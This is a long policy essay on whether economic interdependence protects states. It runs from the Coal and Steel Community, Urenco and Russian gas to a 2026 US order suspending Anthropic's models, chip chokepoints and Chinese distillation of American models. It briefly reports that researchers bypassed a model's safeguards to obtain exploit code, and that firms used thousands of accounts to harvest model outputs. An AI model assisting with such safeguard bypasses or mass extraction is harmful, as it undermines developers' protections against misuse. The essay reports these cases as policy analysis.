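In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise was part of a settlement in which the Western allies ended their occupation and admitted West Germany to NATO, and Britain agreed to keep four divisions and a tactical air force in mainland Europe. An agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact of seven states, was responsible for checking German compliance.

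The promise still allowed West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons from abroad or help make them in another country. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister discussed joint production with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the talks. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. By then its air force was training to drop American nuclear bombs in a war, so the country still had the protection of nuclear weapons after giving up the right to make them.

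West Germany's other promise came earlier and concerned coal and steel, which every large army needed. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German production under a common authority, which he said would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952 under a fifty-year treaty.

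A nine-person High Authority ran the Community, and its members could not take instructions from their governments. The Authority raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel production and lent some of it to companies for new equipment. It could fine companies that broke its rules on prices and cartels, though the companies could appeal to a court. Companies also had to report large investment plans in advance, which would have made it hard for a member country to expand its steel industry for war without the others noticing.

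But the High Authority did not own or guard any mines. A government willing to break the treaty could have seized the mines and steelworks on its territory in a day. The Authority also needed the member governments' consent to impose production quotas during a glut, and they refused it in the coal crisis of 1959. Schuman had hoped the Community would make preparations for war impossible, but with these limits it only made them more visible, so it was not a foreclosure guarantee in the terms used for AI.

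West Germany gained more from the European Coal and Steel Community than it gave up. The Allies had been limiting its steel production and deciding how much Ruhr coal and steel it had to export. The Community replaced these one-sided controls with rules that also bound France, and France gained a more secure supply of German coal. The historian Alan Milward, in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), treats the arrangement as a substitute for a peace treaty and says it worked because it served each country's economic interests. John Gillingham, in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991), finds the Community much more successful as diplomacy than as economic regulation.

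Others attribute peace mainly to the alliance with the United States. In *Back to the Future* (1990), the political scientist John Mearsheimer attributes it to the balance between the superpowers and to their nuclear weapons. He thinks American protection made economic cooperation possible, because West European countries no longer had to fear each other. Sebastian Rosato's *Europe United* (2011) likewise explains integration as a response to the Soviet threat.

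Shared control of coal and steel was evidently not enough to reassure France about West Germany. In 1954, two years after the European Coal and Steel Community was established, the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army that would have included German soldiers. France accepted German rearmament a few months later, on terms that put West Germany inside NATO, kept British troops on the mainland and limited German weapons.

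Later events fit Mearsheimer's view less well. He expected Europe to become more dangerous after the Cold War, but France and Germany did not become rivals again, even though American troop numbers in Germany fell by more than half from the 1980s to the 1990s. NATO survived, so this doesn't prove that integration had taken over NATO's role. Most likely, NATO provided the security, while the Community removed an economic quarrel that could have weakened the alliance.

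### Shares in a uranium plant

Uranium enrichment raises a problem similar to that of frontier AI, because the same plant can serve civilian or military purposes. Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235, the type that splits easily. A little enrichment makes reactor fuel, and much more makes material for a bomb.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. Their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries and one in the United States. Each government has a say in what the company may do with the technology, so none can easily use it for weapons or sell it without the others. West Germany got a secure supply of fuel while reassuring its neighbours, who would have worried much more about a purely German plant.

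Urenco's partners later extended the arrangement to countries that may use centrifuges but not learn how to make them. The plants in New Mexico and at Tricastin in southern France receive them as "black boxes", closed units that hide their design from the operators. This secrecy matters because Urenco's technology had leaked before. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons.

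In the mid-1970s the Shah's government in Iran lent about $1 billion towards Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant also at Tricastin, and acquired an indirect 10% share. In return, Iran gained the right to buy a tenth of the plant's production. Its revolutionary government cancelled most of the nuclear programme in 1979 and stopped paying. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two countries argued over the loan for more than a decade, until France agreed in 1991 to repay it with interest. Iran kept its share but never received fuel from the plant.

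Iranian officials have often used this history to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Iran broke off the contract first and had no working power reactor that needed the fuel. Still, the dispute showed that the share was of little use to Iran once relations with France had collapsed.

| | Where the plant is | Access to the technology | What remains if the partners fall out |
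|---|---|---|---|
| Germany in Urenco | Partly at home | Shared | A working plant and people who understand it |
| France with closed centrifuges | At home | None | A working plant that it cannot easily expand or renew |
| Iran in Eurodif | In France | None | A claim for money |

The value of ownership without physical control therefore depends largely on the host's willingness to honour it. A shareholder can go to court or vote at a meeting, which can protect a country well against high prices or a supplier that prefers other customers, but offers little protection against a government that has decided not to deliver. A country that paid for part of an AI data centre abroad would be in Iran's position, while one with foreign chips in its own data centre would be closer to France's, although the chips would lose their value sooner than centrifuges, which can run for decades.

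### Germany and Russian gas

West Germany agreed in 1970 to supply steel pipes to the Soviet Union in return for gas. The deal was part of *Ostpolitik*, a policy of better relations with the communist countries. Its supporters hoped that contact would make the Soviet Union less threatening. Later German governments applied the idea to Russia under the slogan "change through trade", and also expected Russia to avoid a conflict that would make it lose its best customers.

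For a long time, events encouraged those who expected trade to restrain the Soviet Union. Soviet gas kept reaching West Germany through the tense early 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried and failed to stop a new pipeline from Siberia. But NATO was also deterring the Soviet Union from attacking West Germany in those years, so the steady deliveries are weak evidence that trade would have restrained it without NATO.

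Germany continued to rely on Russian gas after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It supported European sanctions, but the next year German and other European companies agreed with Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, to build Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline system under the Baltic. Gazprom also took over Germany's largest gas storage site. By 2021 Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports, and Germany had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied gas by ship.

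Germany suspended approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, but Russia still launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two days later. Russia cut deliveries through the older Nord Stream pipelines in stages from June and stopped them completely by early September. European gas prices briefly rose above €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times their usual level before 2021. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had supported Nord Stream 2 as foreign minister, admitted that holding on to it had been a mistake.

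Germany coped better than many had feared. In *What If?* (2022), Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost it between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Industry used less gas, Norway and other suppliers sold more, and Germany opened its first floating gas terminal in December 2022. The government announced up to €200 billion to help households and companies, and nationalised the gas importer Uniper. Russia suffered a lasting loss because the pipelines that served Europe could not carry the gas to Asia.

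The gas trade neither restrained Russia nor gave it control over German policy. Germany kept arming Ukraine after deliveries stopped. Hirschman's measure of influence, how much each side would lose and how long it would need to adjust, explains this quite well. Russia could hurt Germany badly for one winter, but over several years it needed the European market more than Germany needed Russian gas. Russia accepted the loss of that market because it evidently wanted Ukraine more.

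### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that governments care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade in future. A state that depends heavily on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but if it expects its partners to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker. Copeland uses this to explain why close trade sometimes comes before peace and sometimes before war.

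Suppose continued trade is worth 40 to a state, losing it is worth −60, and war is worth −10. If the state thinks there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 36 minus 6, or 30. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, peace is worth 12 minus 42, or −30, and war looks better. If the state depended on trade twice as much, so that continued trade was worth 80 and losing it −120, peace would be worth 60 in the first case and −60 in the second. Greater dependence therefore makes peace more attractive to a state that expects trade to continue, but less attractive to one that doubts it.

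Japan fits the theory both before and after its defeat. In 1941 it bought around 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and it attacked in December. After 1952 it could expect reliable access to oil and to American customers, so it had no economic reason to fight for either. The Coal and Steel Community had a similar effect on France and West Germany, because its fifty-year treaty gave both some confidence about future supplies. But American power also made it almost impossible for Japan or West Germany to contemplate a new war, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the expectations mattered by themselves.

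Russia is a better test, but the result is unclear. European countries had promised to burn much less fossil fuel, and Nord Stream 2 still lacked permission to operate. A Russian government that expected its gas sales to shrink had less to lose from a war, as Copeland's theory predicts. But Russia had just finished building that expensive pipeline, and its customers had kept buying gas after it took Crimea. It may have invaded Ukraine partly because it expected them to keep buying again, in which case confidence about future trade made aggression seem less risky.

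Copeland's theory is also hard to disprove without prewar evidence of what leaders expected. Vladimir Putin's public case against Ukraine was mostly about history, nationality and NATO rather than trade. The theory works best when a state fears losing something it cannot do without. Advanced chips may be such a good for China, and if Copeland is right, American plans to tighten export controls are more dangerous than a low but steady level of sales.

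## Whether dependence on foreign chips and models protects or exposes

In June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, including people in the countries that make the chips and machines those models depend on. Until then, losing access to frontier AI was mostly a hypothetical danger for America's allies.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Anthropic had announced less than two weeks before the ban that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

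The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

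Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But if its tests were sound, the order could not have kept this ability from America's rivals, because one of the models Anthropic names, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese.

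Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. For years the controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Lawfare also found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

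Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to all foreigners. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly makes answering a foreigner's question to a model an export, because the user never sees its weights or code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the essay points out that the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer.

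On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Commerce asking it to explain what they called a significant new application of its powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little time for a court to rule. A weak legal basis would have been little help to a foreign customer anyway, since the models had stopped working the same evening.

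OpenAI faced a softer restriction. On 26 June it released its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners, and the US government approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says the government requested this and objects to such a process as a long-term default. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the government barred a public release. In either case, a foreign company could not use the model unless it was one of the approved partners.

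Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. None of the published commitments gives an allied government advance notice or a say if the US government imposes such controls again.

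Foreign users had one accidental protection in that American customers had also lost Fable and wanted it back just as much. That protection may not last, because a future order could leave Americans' access untouched once developers can reliably identify which users are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to work this out. The approval of 26 June already favoured American organisations.

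### Appeals, funds and second thoughts

The leaders of the G7 countries met in Evian, France, five days after the order. Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on deploying the best models through "trusted partners". The National (2026) reports that these partners might be countries or companies, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the meeting that sharing was in both sides' interest. Macron and von der Leyen made appeals rather than threats, although Europe makes machines that American chipmaking cannot do without.

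European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment in models and chips on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. In India, the software founder Sridhar Vembu wanted the government to steer organisations towards smaller open models, including Chinese ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026).

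Most European companies still put performance ahead of independence, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, which also reports that the EU relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. By October, EU leaders were talking less about building frontier models and more about using them, according to a Brussels report republished by the Armenian news site Mitk. A spokesperson for Mistral, the leading European developer, called this a strategic mistake because much of the value stays with whoever builds the technology.

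Seven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, launched a joint AI laboratory on 2 December. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it should reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and start work in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory has over €1 billion in promised resources, not all of it cash, and the states are considering giving it 100 million hours of processor time a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

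That much time would keep about 11,400 processors busy day and night. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for at least four months to train GPT-6 Astra. That is about 290 million chip-hours, or nearly three years of the laboratory's allowance. The laboratory may still do useful research, since it plans to concentrate on models of the physical world and scientific tools, but it will not replace Fable. One of the laboratory's founding partners is also an American chip designer, AMD.

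### What chokepoints have won for Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

The order applied to Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean citizens like everyone else, although the AI industry cannot easily replace what their countries make.

ASML's most advanced machines produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make this work reliably, so money alone will not produce a competitor soon. TSMC's advantage comes more from experience. It produces a high share of working chips from complicated processes, and a customer that wants to move to another manufacturer has to redesign its chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of vertical connections, and each new version has to pass long tests with the processor it will be used with.

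The Netherlands has used its position mainly to keep control of its own rules. Under American pressure, it has withheld the licence to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and it began to restrict some older machines in 2023. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Dutch government therefore still issues the licences, but it has moved a long way towards the policy the United States wanted. ASML is also vulnerable to American pressure because it develops and makes its light sources in San Diego.

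South Korea's memory makers have large factories in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment. The United States gave them open-ended permission in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that permission, and it later granted approval for 2026 only. The companies kept their factories running, but they now have to ask again each year.

In trade talks in 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. In return it got lower tariffs and an assurance that its chips would face terms no worse than those given to comparable exporters. Nvidia also agreed that October to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 advanced processors, but this was a commercial agreement, and Washington could still block deliveries.

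The United States has pressed Taiwan hardest to move production. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to at least $250 billion of investment by its companies and the same amount in credit guarantees, and the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, which Taiwan's vice-premier called impossible. Taiwan had already rejected an even split of production, and it requires TSMC to keep its newest processes in Taiwan.

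Taiwan has therefore slowed the move without stopping it. Some Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because an invasion would cut off chips that both China and the United States need. China has not invaded, but it did not invade before TSMC became important either. Each advanced factory in Arizona gives the United States slightly less reason to defend the island. Taiwan can hardly threaten to withhold chips to prevent this, because it buys most of its weapons from the United States.

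### How China used rare earths

China supplies about 90% of the world's refined rare earths, metals that go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Car factories were running short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May.

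The two governments cut their tariffs that month, but the Americans complained that licences were still slow to arrive, and they restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences and the United States lifted the software restriction. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a processor it had designed for China to satisfy earlier controls. Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets.

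A second round followed in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths. It also announced that foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side suspended its new rule for a year.

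Financial markets also gave Trump reasons to lower tariffs, so rare earths do not explain every concession. The concessions on the software restriction and the blacklist rule are better evidence of the influence of rare earths, because American officials normally insist that they do not trade away national security export controls.

China also lost very little by withholding rare earths. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, but much larger industries could not operate without them. Because China does not rely on the United States for defence, Washington had fewer ways to retaliate than it would have against Taiwan or South Korea.

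The Dutch had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In September 2025 their government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars, which cost a few cents each. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, where the company packages most of those chips. Carmakers ran short, and in November the Dutch government gave way and suspended its order, even though the Netherlands has leverage of its own through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

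The leverage will weaken as other countries build their own plants. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company expects to open a large magnet factory in 2028. China's suspension of its October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026. When Trump and Xi met nine days later, CNA still described a fragile truce. China had never suspended the licence requirements it introduced in April 2025, so it could tighten supplies again without announcing a new policy.

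### Selling chips to China

Supporters of chip sales want China to depend on American chips as America depends on Chinese rare earths. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese developers who write for Nvidia's chips will stay with American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market. In July 2025, Lutnick said that America should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted.

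Opponents reply that China mainly lacks computing power, which sales would supply. If Huawei produces 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is Epoch AI's upper estimate, selling China a tenth of Nvidia's output would bring its supply to three and a half times what it could get from Huawei alone. China could also use the extra chips to train frontier models and conduct military research.

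In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful processor than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. In return the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The rule that followed in January limited sales to half the volume Nvidia sold in the United States, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips first.

Chinese officials had discouraged purchases of the H20, partly because they feared it contained hidden controls, and in January the authorities told customs officers to block the H200. The government later approved some purchases by large technology companies, with conditions. At the end of February Nvidia said it had earned no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would allow any in.

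China's hesitation is a problem for the addiction theory, because a government that recognizes the strategy can limit how much its companies rely on the product. The United States also showed that supply was unreliable when it banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A Chinese company that plans several years ahead has good reason to keep developing for Huawei's chips even when it can buy Nvidia's.

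Selling chips is also a poor way to keep a buyer dependent, because they work for years after delivery and the seller cannot take them back. Renting out computing power would give the United States much more control, since it could end the service in a day. Yet the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to limit what China can build, but it gives up the kind of dependence the United States could most easily use.

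### Membership without guaranteed access

The United States has tried to coordinate its allies' control over chokepoints with its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models, against what the founding declaration calls countries of concern. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

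Members declare that they will protect sensitive technology, coordinate investment and reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers. The declaration is not legally binding. It offers members joint projects and a place in discussions, but does not entitle them to buy a certain number of chips or use American models.

The June order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Membership might still help a government get a licence sooner or hear about a restriction before it takes effect. However, a supplier country that joins promises to help protect the supply chain but gets no equivalent promise that the United States will keep supplying that country. Macron's trusted partners would fill this gap only if the United States accepted limits on when it could withdraw access.

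### Drones and satellites

A country can avoid a sudden loss of access to chips by keeping them on its own soil, but its enemies can then attack them there. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and other customers lost services, and Amazon advised users in the region to move their work elsewhere.

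Customers with copies of their systems in other countries could recover fastest. Many governments require sensitive data to stay at home so that they depend less on foreigners, but these rules make such copies harder to arrange. The strikes also weaken the hope that American investment deters attacks, at least by a country already at war with the United States. Iran may have chosen the buildings because an American company owned them.

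Ukraine's army has long depended on a foreign service, the Starlink satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to direct artillery and drones. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian offensive that month, but SpaceX disputed the report.

Poland pays for many of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, but that did not give either country a say in where they work. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and cut Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. Ukraine had no European network of similar size to replace Starlink. The closest, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has less than a tenth as many satellites.

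Starlink has still helped Ukraine far more than it has harmed it. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine began to allow only registered terminals, which disconnected Russian forces using smuggled ones. Russia had depended on a service that SpaceX had never agreed to supply, so it had nobody to bargain with.

### Developers and their suppliers

AI companies depend on one another in much the same way. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and sells them through Google's and Amazon's clouds. Google and Amazon have each invested billions in Anthropic, and both make competing models. One of these partners produced the research that led to the June order, and Anthropic then needed Amazon's help to review the evidence and get its products back.

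Google and Amazon have reasons not to press such an advantage too far, since each earns money from Anthropic's purchases and would lose part of its investment if the company failed. Anthropic can also move some work between them, although it has to rewrite software for each type of chip. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone for cloud services, but it now also buys from Oracle and Amazon and planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from Cerebras. All these suppliers are American, so using several protects OpenAI against any one of them but not against the US government. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

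Apple is less exposed. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next generation of AI features, including Siri, on Google's Gemini models. The press has reported a price of about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple devices, so it would risk a far larger business if it used Gemini to pressure Apple. Apple also runs the models on its own devices and servers, and has its own researchers.

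Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI that offered OpenAI's models alongside others, has less to bargain with. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, and in August OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access, proposing 12 November as the date. Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare, and it could still offer its own models and those of other companies. The coding company Windsurf had less than a week in June 2025, when Anthropic sharply reduced its access amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. In both cases the supplier acted because a competitor had bought its customer, or seemed about to, and not because the customer had stopped paying.

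### Which dependence protected

Interdependence protected best when the side that might end it would soon lose something large. Google would face such a loss if it stopped supplying Apple, and Washington had a similar reason to settle with China over magnets because American industry needed them. Withholding a lithography machine takes much longer to have an effect, because it delays a factory that might open a year later, while a government can turn off a model in an evening. Dutch and Korean suppliers could do great damage in a long dispute, but they had no way to retaliate quickly against an order that lasted 18 days.

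China could also use its chokepoint because it did not need American protection. Taiwan and South Korea supply goods that are at least as hard to replace. They have won delays, exemptions and better tariffs, but have not persuaded Washington to give up a policy it considered important for security. The Netherlands, also an American ally, has done no better on sales to China.

Buyers' exposure depended heavily on what they would still have if they were cut off. Chips in a domestic data centre keep working, and Cursor could turn to other models. Users who had built their work around Fable had to use older or rival models until it returned. Neither paying for the service, as Poland did for Starlink, nor belonging to the same alliance as the supplier gave the user control.

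Even strong interdependence protects a country only if the other government considers the consequences before it acts. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the June order and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce therefore did not have to ask the State Department how the order would affect allies or whether any of them could retaliate. A right to advance notice and consultation would be a modest request for suppliers to make, and it would give them a chance to use their leverage before they lose access to the models.

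## Whether holding back costs the lead

Chinese AI developers also depend on American models, which they learn from. If much of China's progress comes from following the United States, China would slow down too if the United States slowed down alone. Opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would instead carry on at the same speed and overtake it.

The newsletter ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that the United States could probably slow down and stay ahead, even without an agreement with China. It compared Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by "drafting", or riding close behind the leader.

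### How followers gain

The best-known way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American frontier developers have no better model to copy, so they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. This takes a lot of computing power. A follower can train on the successful answers without running the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

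Chinese companies appear to do this to American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to April testimony to a US Senate committee by Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. In September, Anthropic reported that five firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months.

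Much of this copying concerns programming. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but customers still have to see the code a model writes and many of the steps it takes. A follower can test copied code and keep what works. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks used to train models). Suppliers often sell these more widely and cheaply some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* therefore suggests that being months behind may reflect later access to these inputs rather than worse research.

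Methods spread even when nobody publishes them in full. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Knowing that a result is possible also helps others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Spies may also steal research secrets or a finished model. Stealing the leader's best model would remove most of its lead at once, however fast the leader was working.

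### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, then measures the time between an American model reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it.

The measured lag can change a lot with the date of measurement. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed three months earlier. New models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek later that year did no better, so by December the lag had grown to nearly eight months. The Qwen3 score also has a margin of error that spans about 6.5 points in total. Since the frontier rises by 14 points a year, that alone makes the lag uncertain by more than five months.

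scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match today's best American model. Companies release models at irregular intervals, which makes both uncertain.

Estimates for 2026 also depend on the method. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. But the average difference in score was 8 points, which amounts to nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. In a study of cyber tasks only, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

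Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment concluded that it was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. By late November the gap seemed to be growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that the lag could reach nine months, but notes that a recent change in the index had slightly hurt Chinese models.

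Public release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. American developers often hold their best models for months before releasing them, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this, which would bring Epoch AI's average to about nine months.

### What distillation is worth

The most detailed estimate of how much distillation helps comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), and ChinaTalk builds on it. IFP starts from the leading American developers' computing power, which is about 16 times that of their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate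 that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to about 6.5 months.

That is close to the lag Epoch AI measures, but the figures fit less well once hidden models are counted. If China is nine months behind and the compute advantage is worth 13 months, followers have recovered only four months by all methods together. Either distillation helps less than IFP thinks, or the American compute advantage is worth more than 13 months. The DeepSeek experiments also involved small models, so they are weak evidence of how much copying helps a model near the frontier.

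According to Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a conclusion similar to IFP's, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He thinks data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle view, that distillation helps enormously with skills a developer has not yet learned to train and much less with others. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

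If Chinese models kept pace after the new defences against distillation cut off most of this data, Beren would probably be right. But in November the United States also restricted remote access to advanced chips. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for that month, may slip to early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that losing distillation would mostly affect updates to existing models, while losing chips would affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. A delay to GLM-5.5 would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of losing distillation.

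### What it would cost to use less compute

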